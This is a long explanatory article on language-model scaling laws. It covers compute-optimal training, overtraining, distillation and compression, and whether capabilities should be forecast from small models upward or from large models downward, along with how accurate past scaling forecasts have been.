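# Should scaling laws be read from large models down to small ones? Distillation, small-model capability and the direction of inference

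## What are scaling laws, and in which directions can they be read?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error or test score from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The best-known laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Training the largest models costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once. Researchers therefore train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build.

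The usual direction of inference is from small models to large ones. Some people argue for the opposite direction, in which a large model shows that a network can learn an ability, and better training then brings that ability to smaller models. Comparing the two views requires four quantities and one formula.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model's size (N) is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The amount of data (D) is the number of tokens it trains on.

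At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for that token.

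Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard estimate. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a prediction takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, so C ≈ 6ND. This estimate leaves out some smaller groups of operations, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported itemized counts for six model sizes that were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

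Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in each of these inputs, so each doubling of an input cuts the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters, with ample data, cut the loss by about 5%. The returns diminish steeply, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that halving the loss on the 2020 compute curve takes about a million times as much compute.

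### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and described their losses with a formula that most later work has taken as its starting point:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **E** is the irreducible loss. Several words can reasonably follow most sentences, so even an ideal predictor would often be unsure. E depends on the kind of text.
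- **A/N^α** is the penalty for finite size, the amount by which a perfectly trained model of N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor.
- **B/D^β** is the penalty for finite data. Training stops after D tokens, before the model has become as good as its size allows.

The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to measured losses. The software in the first fit had stopped too early, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-fitted the constants to 240 data points recovered from one of the original plots. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. Some of these estimates are imprecise. For example, the standard error of B is more than half of B.

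DeepMind used roughly the same compute to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the re-fitted constants, Gopher's size penalty is 0.050 and its data penalty is 0.132, for a loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. E makes up nearly all of the loss in both cases. The losses differ by only about 0.03, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

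Adding two separate penalties is convenient but may not be the best form. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) studied small models that saw their data up to four times. The additive formula had about three times the error of one in which the scarcer of the two resources dominates.

### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

With compute fixed, D equals C/(6N), so every added parameter costs some tokens. A model is compute-optimal when it has the split between the two that gives the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation: put C/(6N) in place of D, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. After rearranging, the condition is

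αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties, each multiplied by its exponent, must be equal. Chinchilla comes close, with 0.028 for each. Gopher has 0.017 for model size and 0.048 for data, so it was too large for its data.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, that exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. With the re-fitted constants, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by about 16%. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this near-constant ratio. Under the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, most of any extra compute went into parameters.

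Developers often depart from the compute-optimal rule on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of Meta models that ranges from a compute-optimal model to a heavily overtrained one.

| | Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 39 | about 1,900 |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 7 × 10^23 |
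| Operations per token in use | 810 billion | 16 billion |

Meta fitted its own scaling law to its own data, and for the larger budget the law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The 405B model is therefore close to optimal at 39 tokens per parameter, and the optimal ratio is not always 20. The 8B model was trained far past the optimal ratio, which is called overtraining. By the rule of 20, the same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters to a lower loss. But the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, so overtraining is not necessarily a mistake.

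The compute-optimal calculation ignores the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with extra training. Training then takes more compute, but running the smaller model saves more than that, so total compute falls by 17%. Smaller models also need less memory and can run on cheaper hardware.

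Overtraining is now normal practice. Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models (models before fine-tuning) whose developers had published both parameter and training-token counts. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

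### Distillation, pruning and quantization

A small model can improve by training on more data or by learning from a larger model. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named and described the original form, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

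Two related methods, which *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) lists alongside distillation, shrink an existing network. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization stores the numbers in the network with less precision. Quantization saves memory without changing the parameter count, N. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, but both versions count as the same size in a scaling law. Claims about "small" models are therefore easier to check when it is clear whether "small" refers to parameter count or memory.

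### Reading upward and reading downward

Reading a scaling law upward means inferring what large models will do from measurements on small ones. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) fitted a loss formula to five training runs with models of up to 411 million parameters. They used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. Each prediction used about 300 times less compute than training the larger model.

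Reading downward means inferring what small models can be made to do from the results of large ones. In an early experiment by Hinton and colleagues on recognizing handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A network with about half as many parameters made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs. Anyone who had seen only the 146 errors would have underestimated what a network of that size could do.

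The experiment is weaker evidence for teaching than it first appears, because the untaught small network was trained without regularization, the standard protection against memorizing the training examples. The large network was heavily regularized and also trained on shifted copies of the images. A better ordinary training run might have closed part of the gap. Either way, the small network's 146 errors were not due to its size.

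A single project can use both readings. Meta used runs of up to 10^22 operations to choose the size of Llama 3 405B and forecast its benchmark scores, then used the finished model to improve the smaller models in the family.

However, the formula does not support them equally. The published laws describe models trained from scratch on a fixed kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues used one mixture of sources for their main fit and trained for less than one pass over the data. Their formula has no term for a teacher model or for data quality. Changing either can change the constants, and the formula cannot be used to predict by how much.

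With the re-fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.02 for a model with Llama 3 8B's size and token count trained on Chinchilla's kind of text, which is worse than Chinchilla's 1.97. Llama 3 8B nevertheless scored 69.4% on MMLU, slightly above Chinchilla. The comparison is rough and does not isolate any one cause, because the Llama figure is for a fine-tuned model and Meta also changed the data and the training recipe. But it shows how much results at a given size can vary when the factors that the formula holds fixed change.

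Hoffmann and colleagues define the size penalty in theory by the best possible model of N parameters. They estimate it, as A/N^α, by extrapolating from ordinary training runs to unlimited data. The fitted value therefore reflects what one way of training achieves, which may or may not be the best that N parameters can do. If it is the best, no teacher can push a student's loss below E + A/N^α on the same text.

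Reading a scaling law from large models down to small ones therefore also assumes that what the large model has learned fits into fewer parameters, and that some training method can put it there. The formula neither supports this assumption nor rules it out. Only experiments can settle it, and the answer may differ for loss, reasoning and stored facts.

### Experiments, designs and forecasts

Arguments about the direction of reading often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

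One use of scaling laws is deciding which experiments to run. Meta trained several small models on each candidate data mixture, used them to predict how a large model would do on each, and tested the most promising mixture at larger scale. This works as long as the small runs rank the mixtures correctly, even if the predicted losses are all somewhat off.

The best model to build with a given compute budget depends on how it will be used. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered users who draw many answers to the same question and need only one to be right. Drawing k answers from a model with N parameters takes about 2Nk operations per token, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. Their fits to 106 models of under 1 billion parameters favored models far smaller and more overtrained than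 the rule of 20 implies, and the overtrained models they then built did better than compute-optimal ones. This result concerns how to allocate compute and leaves open how capable a small model can become.

A formula that works well for designing models can work poorly for forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla formula is meant for choosing the ratio of parameters to tokens. It predicted the losses of larger runs poorly, and its shortcomings grew as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widened. The direction of reading also changes what the forecast is about. An upward forecast concerns a model that nobody has trained yet, while a downward forecast estimates how small a later model could be and still have an ability that some model already has.

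## Why do some people say the laws should be read from large models down?

The downward reading began as practical advice. A developer with limited memory for running a model can train a small model for a long time, or train a larger one and shrink it. If shrinking works better, small models trained directly are a poor guide to how capable a small model can be. Later writers added that large models can improve the training data for small ones, and that developers build some large models mainly to help train other models.

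### Train large, then compress

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, tested the advice on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained versions with 3 to 24 layers on about 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and books. Each version trained for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, so the larger ones completed fewer training steps. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on two tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, before compressing it.

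Quantization divided the range of the parameters into equal steps and rounded each parameter to the nearest step, using 8, 6 or 4 bits. Pruning set the smallest 15% of the parameters to zero, trained the model a little more to recover its accuracy, and repeated this until as many as 90% were zero.

The larger models lost less accuracy when their parameters were pruned or stored in fewer bits. At almost every memory budget, the most accurate model was a large, heavily compressed one. Pruning 30 to 40% of the parameters and storing the rest at 6 to 8 bits worked particularly well.

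The larger models were further from finishing their training, which may have made them easier to compress. Li and colleagues therefore quantized models from several stages of training, and found that the stage made hardly any difference while size still made a large one. They also found that rounding and pruning changed the parameters of deeper models by smaller amounts, though they could not explain why.

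The pruning result is the most directly relevant to scaling laws, because quantization doesn't change the parameter count. Among networks with the same number of nonzero parameters, those that started out large generally did better. However, this comparison somewhat favors the pruned networks, because the pattern of zeros also holds information, which a computer has to store to save any memory.

The advantage also depended on having plenty of data. With 5% of the training text, the largest models no longer learned faster than medium-sized ones, and with 1% they did worse because they overfitted. Quantizing below 4 bits severely reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues left out distillation because, they said, it can add a lot of computation or greatly reduce accuracy, so their experiment supports compressing large models but provides little evidence about distilling them.

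Part of this advice is out of date. Li and colleagues, like Kaplan and colleagues in the same year, favored training very large models and stopping early. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that a training budget should go to a smaller model and more data. Their finding changes how large a model to train, but it doesn't settle whether to compress the model afterwards.

### The case for overtraining, and a reply

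Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind employee, recommended nearly the opposite in *Large language models aren't trained enough* (2023). Companies kept telling Timbers that they wanted to train a compute-optimal model. Timbers replied that this aim was right for a research lab but wrong for a company with users, because running a popular model soon costs more than training it.

The post roughly estimates when spending on use would pass spending on training for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Training cost perhaps $5 million, and OpenAI charged about $8 per million tokens, so the two would be equal after 625 billion tokens. At 300 tokens per response, that is about 2 billion responses, or three weeks at 100 million a day. (Timbers wrote 20 billion responses and 200 days, an error that makes the argument look weaker than it is.) The real break-even point would come later,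 since a price normally includes a profit.

Timbers also read figures off the training curves of LLaMA, a family of Meta models. The 65-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 1.7 after 600 billion tokens, while the 33-billion-parameter model, about half the size, needed 800 billion, a third more. This is weaker support for overtraining than it looks, because it compares a roughly compute-optimal model with an undertrained one. At that loss, the smaller model had seen 24 tokens per parameter, close to the rule of 20, and the larger model had seen only 9. By the 6ND estimate, the smaller model also used about 32% less training compute to get there.

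The GPT-3 family is a better test. Timbers estimated that the 13-billion-parameter version would need about ten times as much compute to match the full model, but would then be about 13 times cheaper to run. He conceded that the full model would almost certainly reach a lower loss in the end. Models can only be shrunk so far this way. In *Go smol or go home*, de Vries estimated that the smallest practical model is about 30% of the compute-optimal size and needs twice the compute.

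On compression, Timbers answered that a developer can distill or quantize a small model too, and should do so in addition to training it for longer.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also titled *Large language models aren't trained enough*, objected that users want the best model that fits their running budget, whatever its size when training ended, and that this model may start out much larger. In the commenter's hypothetical example, a compute-optimal model has a loss 10% lower than an overtrained small one. Quantization then raises that loss by 1–2%, which still leaves it about 8% lower than the small model's.

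The arithmetic is right. If the overtrained model has a loss of 2.00, the compute-optimal model has a loss of 1.80, which quantization raises to between 1.82 and 1.84. That is still 8 to 9% lower than 2.00.

The assumed 10% is the problem. The table compares a model with the size and token count of Llama 3 8B to two larger models trained with the same compute. The losses come from the Chinchilla formula with the re-fitted constants.

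| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 2.02 | 16 GB | 4 GB | 16 billion |
| 32 billion | 3.75 trillion | 1.98 | 64 GB | 16 GB | 64 billion |
| 77 billion | 1.55 trillion | 1.97 | 155 GB | 39 GB | 155 billion |

The compute-optimal model has 77 billion parameters, and its loss is only 2.6% lower than the 8-billion-parameter model's. A loss 10% lower would be 1.82, which is the formula's irreducible loss, so no amount of compute would reach it.

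The 77-billion-parameter model doesn't fit either. Even at 4 bits it takes up 39 gigabytes, against 16 for the small model at full precision. The 32-billion-parameter model does fit at 4 bits, and before quantization its loss is 2.2% lower than the small model's. If quantization adds 1% to the loss, a gain of 1.3% remains, and if it adds 2%, the gain is only 0.3%. The 32-billion-parameter model also performs four times as many operations per token as the small one.

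The reply is sound in principle, but the size of the benefit depends on the numbers. Small differences in loss can matter, as they did for Gopher and Chinchilla. The choice also depends on whether memory or computation is the tighter limit. Timbers was right that a developer can quantize the small model too, in this case down to 4 gigabytes, so compression favors starting large only if large models lose less performance from it, as Li and colleagues found for RoBERTa.

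Another commenter in the thread objected to overtraining because larger models learn more from each piece of data. On this view, a small overtrained model may be fine as a store of internet text but poor at picking up new tasks from a few examples. The person who had shared the link argued that forecasts based on the published laws needed revising, because those laws did not account for running the finished model. That argument shows that the compute-optimal size is a bad prediction of what companies will build, but not that forecasters should start from large models.

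### Larger before smaller

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argued that models had to get larger before they could get smaller. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o mini, one of several cheap models that performed well for their price.

Karpathy attributed the size of the best models to wasteful training. Developers train a model to predict internet text, which rewards it for memorizing obscure facts and even strings of random-looking characters. The same text contains examples of good thinking, but they are mixed in with all that knowledge, so a model has to absorb a great deal of it to learn from the examples.

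Large models can help separate them. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* quotes Karpathy as saying that large models can rewrite the training text into "ideal, synthetic formats". A model trained on the rewritten text then helps write the next version, and so on until there is a "perfect training set". Karpathy thought that even GPT-2, a 2019 design with 1.5 billion parameters, would seem smart after training on such data, though it might do a little worse on MMLU because it would not remember all of its chemistry.

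Compression carries over a large model's parameters, but here the small model receives only text from the large one. It could start from random parameters and never see the large model's probabilities. "Trained from scratch" is therefore ambiguous, because it can describe a small model trained on raw web pages or one trained on pages that a stronger model rewrote. The two are very different evidence about what a model of their size can hold.

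Karpathy called his prediction that very small models could think well a bet. It assumes that reasoning needs few parameters once the facts are removed, which is an empirical question, and abilities differ a good deal in how well they transfer to small models. The Decoder pointed out that small models could still gain from more parameters and computation, even with excellent data. Better data should also help large models, so Karpathy could be right about small models and they could still trail the large models of their time.

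### Large models as teachers

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, took the argument further in a January 2025 LessWrong comment about o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model was expensive to run, and many readers wondered who would pay for it. Branwen suggested that much of the point of such a model was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 eventually finds the right answer to a problem, a developer can delete the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution.

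On this view, the most expensive work in data centers produces a very capable model that the public does not see. The public gets smaller, cheaper models made from it. Branwen compared this to DeepMind's Go programs, which became stronger than any human player and cheap to run.

Branwen also wrote in the comment that enthusiasm for small overtrained models rested on the "obviously false assumption" that nobody could distill, quantize or prune a large one. The 2023 reply had made the same point and mentioned distillation, but its worked example used only quantization. Distillation makes the argument stronger because the developer can choose any size for the student model, whereas quantization could fit the table's 77-billion-parameter model into 16 gigabytes only by going below 2 bits per parameter.

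But "obviously false" is too strong. Distillation may work and still not save compute, because somebody has to train the teacher and then run it over a large amount of text or many problems. If the teacher already exists for another purpose, most of that compute has already been used. But if a company wants one small model and has no teacher, overtraining may still be the better use of its compute. Apple researchers have fitted a scaling law to work out when distillation is worthwhile, as Import AI (2025) reported.

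Branwen's examples of companies using the strategy were guesses. One was that Anthropic had kept a large Claude Opus model private and distilled it into a cheaper model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is popularly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Another was that Google's fast Flash models came from larger Gemini models, including an unannounced reasoning model. Branwen inferred this from prices, speeds and what the announcements left out.

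Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted the first guess within days. He said that no "larger or more expensive model" had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, this denial covered the rumor that Sonnet was trained on data from an unreleased Opus 3.5. Amodei also said Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original version of June 2024 better than the October update. The denial may therefore not cover everything Branwen had in mind, but no public evidence now supports the guess.

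The downward position, as these writers have built it up, contains three separate claims. Someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Claim (a): a small model trained from scratch shows only a lower bound

Taken literally, this claim is hard to deny. If a model with 8 billion parameters scores 60% on a test, then 8 billion parameters are enough to score at least 60%. People disagree about how much higher a model of that size could score.

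*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes training as learning ever rarer and more complex patterns until the model runs out of capacity or the training signal becomes too faint against the noise. The learning curve can look equally flat in both cases. A teacher model or cleaner data can help when the signal is too faint, which means that ordinary training understated what a model of that size can learn. When the model has run out of capacity, they can help only if the developer is willing to have it learn less of something else.

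Researchers could test for a large gap by trying many methods at one model size. They could overtrain one model, prune a larger one down to that size, distill others from several teachers, and train another on rewritten text. If all of these models scored about the same as one trained in the ordinary way, that would suggest ordinary training was already near the limit. The ordinary model would have to be trained well, unlike the unregularized network in the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues.

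A more basic objection is that a large model having an ability does not prove that a small one can have it. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each can store at most 128 billion bits, however good its teacher, so a long enough list of unrelated facts will not fit. A general method for solving equations may need far less space. A successful small model shows that a model of its size can have that particular ability, provided that the test uses new kinds of question. Otherwise, the student may have learned to answer only the kinds that the teacher's examples covered.

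### Claim (b): the large model is a necessary step

Karpathy argues that models *have to* get larger first. A weaker claim is that building a large model is the quickest or cheapest way to get a good small one. The weaker claim could be true even if some good small models had no teacher, as long as they took longer or cost more to build.

A single small model would refute the strong version if it matched a distilled model of the same size without using anything a larger model had written, selected or graded. Such a model is difficult to produce because a lot of recent web text came from AI systems. Researchers also sometimes describe models as self-taught when a larger model helped at the start. In Microsoft's rStar-Math project of early 2025, for example, small models improved at mathematics over several rounds of training on generated solutions, but the first round used solutions from a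 much larger DeepSeek model.

If Amodei's account is accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a model can lead its field without a larger teacher. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so it cannot serve as a counterexample about small models.

The Go programs that Branwen cited count against the strong version. AlphaZero had no larger network to learn from. It searched through many possible moves, found better ones than its network would have chosen without searching, and trained the network on the results. A model that uses more computation on each answer can therefore take the place of a larger teacher. Branwen acknowledged the power of search but said that its benefits level off quickly, and that further gains then require a better model.

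A game of Go also ends with a winner, which provides a signal of success that most tasks lack. Another participant in the 2025 discussion asked where an equivalent signal would come from in other tasks. A developer can run a program or compare a numerical answer with the known solution, but checking automatically whether a book summary is good is much harder. Where no such check is available, a stronger model's judgment is more useful, so there is a better case for needing a large model.

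### Claim (c): today's frontier predicts tomorrow's small models

This claim matters most to a forecaster, and it depends on more conditions than the other two. The ability must fit into a smaller model, somebody must have a method for putting it there, and somebody must want to pay for it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a plausible mechanism: once a frontier model can write out good reasoning, developers can train smaller and cheaper models to imitate it. But it also lists other reasons why the cost of an ability falls, including better software for running models, shorter reasoning and cheaper hardware. A lower price therefore doesn't by itself show that a smaller model has acquired the ability, because the company may be running a model of the same size more efficiently.

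The claim that small models will eventually do what frontier models do now cannot be proved wrong unless it specifies a size and a date, because its supporters can always ask for more time. A testable version would say, for example, that a model with 10 billion parameters will match a particular frontier model on a particular kind of programming task within two years. One missed deadline would be weak evidence against the claim. The evidence would be stronger if small models fell further behind on some type of ability year after year, even though developers had good teacher models and a reason to use them.

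Unreleased teacher models would make the test harder. If a company finishes a large model, keeps it private and sells a smaller model distilled from it, outsiders see the small model first. They may conclude that it needed no teacher, or that small models follow the frontier more closely than they do. To measure the delay accurately, a forecaster would need to know when the ability first appeared inside the company.

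## How well do small models predict large ones?

Developers have used scaling laws to predict large models from small ones for long enough that outsiders can compare many of their forecasts with the finished models. Their forecasts of loss have been good when they trained the small models well, but their forecasts of particular abilities have been much less consistent.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. The researchers fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained in the same way, where C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. None of the smaller models used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, but the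 curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. If OpenAI increased parameters and tokens at the same rate, the largest of those models had about 1/100 of GPT-4's parameters.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in the HumanEval test, this time from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group whose results OpenAI published in detail and almost as good for four others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

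OpenAI limited this second forecast to problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because a success rate of zero gives no trend to extrapolate. The forecast therefore covered only skills that the small models already had in a weak form. OpenAI also described a task on which GPT-4 did well although earlier models had become worse as they grew, so extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast in the wrong direction.

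*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a similar success, in which a team predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. It also points out that experiments on small models alone cannot show whether their results hold for large ones. Testing that requires training a larger model. Published successes may also overstate how reliable such predictions are, since companies have little reason to announce a forecast that failed.

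### The Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The most important failure was in predicting how large a model to build. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it grows as C^0.50. For 1,000 times as much compute, the first law gives 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens, while the second gives about 32 times as many of each. Developers followed the first law when they chose the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which were too large for their data.

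Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start (warmup) and lower it later (decay). Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the decay to the length of each run.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected one feature of the experiment at a time. The table gives the exponent of C after each change for two web text datasets.

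| Experiment | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The right comparison for the first row is 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured before lowering it to 0.73 with a theoretical correction.

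Three of the changes explain nearly all of the gap:

- **The last layer.** This layer turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.
- **Warmup.** It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. They needed extra tokens just to get past it, so the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly with compute.
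- **Batch size.** Every model read about 524,000 tokens between adjustments to its parameters. The small models therefore made only a few hundred adjustments, which was probably too few.

Learning-rate decay made little difference, and the last experiment matched the 2022 law without it. Hoffmann and colleagues' law was correct, although they misidentified why the earlier law differed from it.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The 2020 count left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but can be half or more of a very small one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and then left out the embeddings. The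 formula implies an exponent of about 0.5, but the simulation gave 0.78 with the re-fitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two studies give different weights to the causes, but both found distortions that were largest in the smallest models and shrank as models grew. Errors of this kind distort an extrapolation most because they change the slope of the curve. If every model's loss had been off by the same proportion, the recommended sizes would have been much closer to correct.

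None of this counts against small experiments as such. Porian and colleagues recovered the 2022 exponent even though their largest model was smaller than the largest in the 2020 study. They did, however, know which answer to look for. In 2020, the main warning came from Kaplan and colleagues themselves, who noted that their equations for compute and data contradicted each other far beyond the sizes they had studied. The recommended amount of data grew too slowly to reach the loss that the compute equation predicted.

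The corrections to warmup and optimizer settings also lowered the loss of small models considerably while barely helping the larger ones. The first small models had therefore performed worse than models of their size can, as supporters of the downward reading would expect. But here, better training settings closed the gap without using a large model.

### Scaling laws down to 4 million parameters

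Many researchers concluded from such troubles that laws based on models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

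With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only at 256. A search this large is practical because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. Choices that researchers had argued about at length mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, so careful tuning seems to remove much of the trouble that Pearce and Song traced to how parameters are counted.

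Small models need a longer search for good settings because fewer settings work well. Among randomly chosen combinations, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, the chance of finding at least one such combination is about 73% with four random tries on the larger model or sixteen on the smaller one. The number of settings that independently affect the loss near its best value also fell as models grew, eventually to about one. A researcher who runs the same short search at every size will therefore get nearly the best loss from the larger models but a poor one from the smallest.

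Lourie and colleagues then tested their method on where to put a transformer's normalization layers, a question that had taken the field about three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a manageable range. The original 2017 design put them after each main block of computation (post-norm), while later designs put them before it (pre-norm). The researchers trained hundreds of versions of both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the fitted scaling laws at 134 million. By their figures, the experiment took about as much compute as training five models of 1 billion parameters.

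Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested and was easier to tune, which agrees with the field's choice. The extrapolated curves were inconclusive. Post-norm appeared to win at some size beyond the tested range when the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they fitted a shared one. They favored pre-norm based on both this result and the tuning difficulties. They already knew the accepted answer, so a question that is still open would be a harder test.

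The irreducible loss, E, makes extrapolation difficult because it is hard to estimate from small models. In the Chinchilla formula with the re-fitted constants, E is only about 43% of the predicted loss for a model with 34 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but 92% of the predicted loss for Chinchilla. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely, so the forecasts diverged at larger sizes. Better tuning does not solve this problem, because estimating E precisely requires larger models or many more small ones.

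The method also requires the training data to stay the same. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they have the same loss, but this no longer holds when the data changes. This restriction matters for the comparison with the downward reading, which relies largely on giving small models better data.

Small runs can still help researchers choose training data if they lower the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare the rankings of data recipes on small and large models. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. With much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. The lower rates are meant to make the small models better at predicting the large models' ranking, rather than to make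 them perform as well as possible.

### Why predictions work best between models of similar size

Whereas the studies so far trained their own models, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 existing models from more than 40 families. Models in a family have the same design and data and differ only in size and training length. The researchers set aside the largest models in each family, fitted scaling laws to the rest and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. In all, they estimated over 1,000 laws.

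The best predictions were typically off by about 4%. Some of that error is unavoidable, because training the same model again from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%, so the scaling laws were useful.

However, a 4% error is large when losses are close together. For a model with a loss of 2.00, it is 0.08, more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The error in comparing two designs may be smaller, because errors in the same direction partly cancel.

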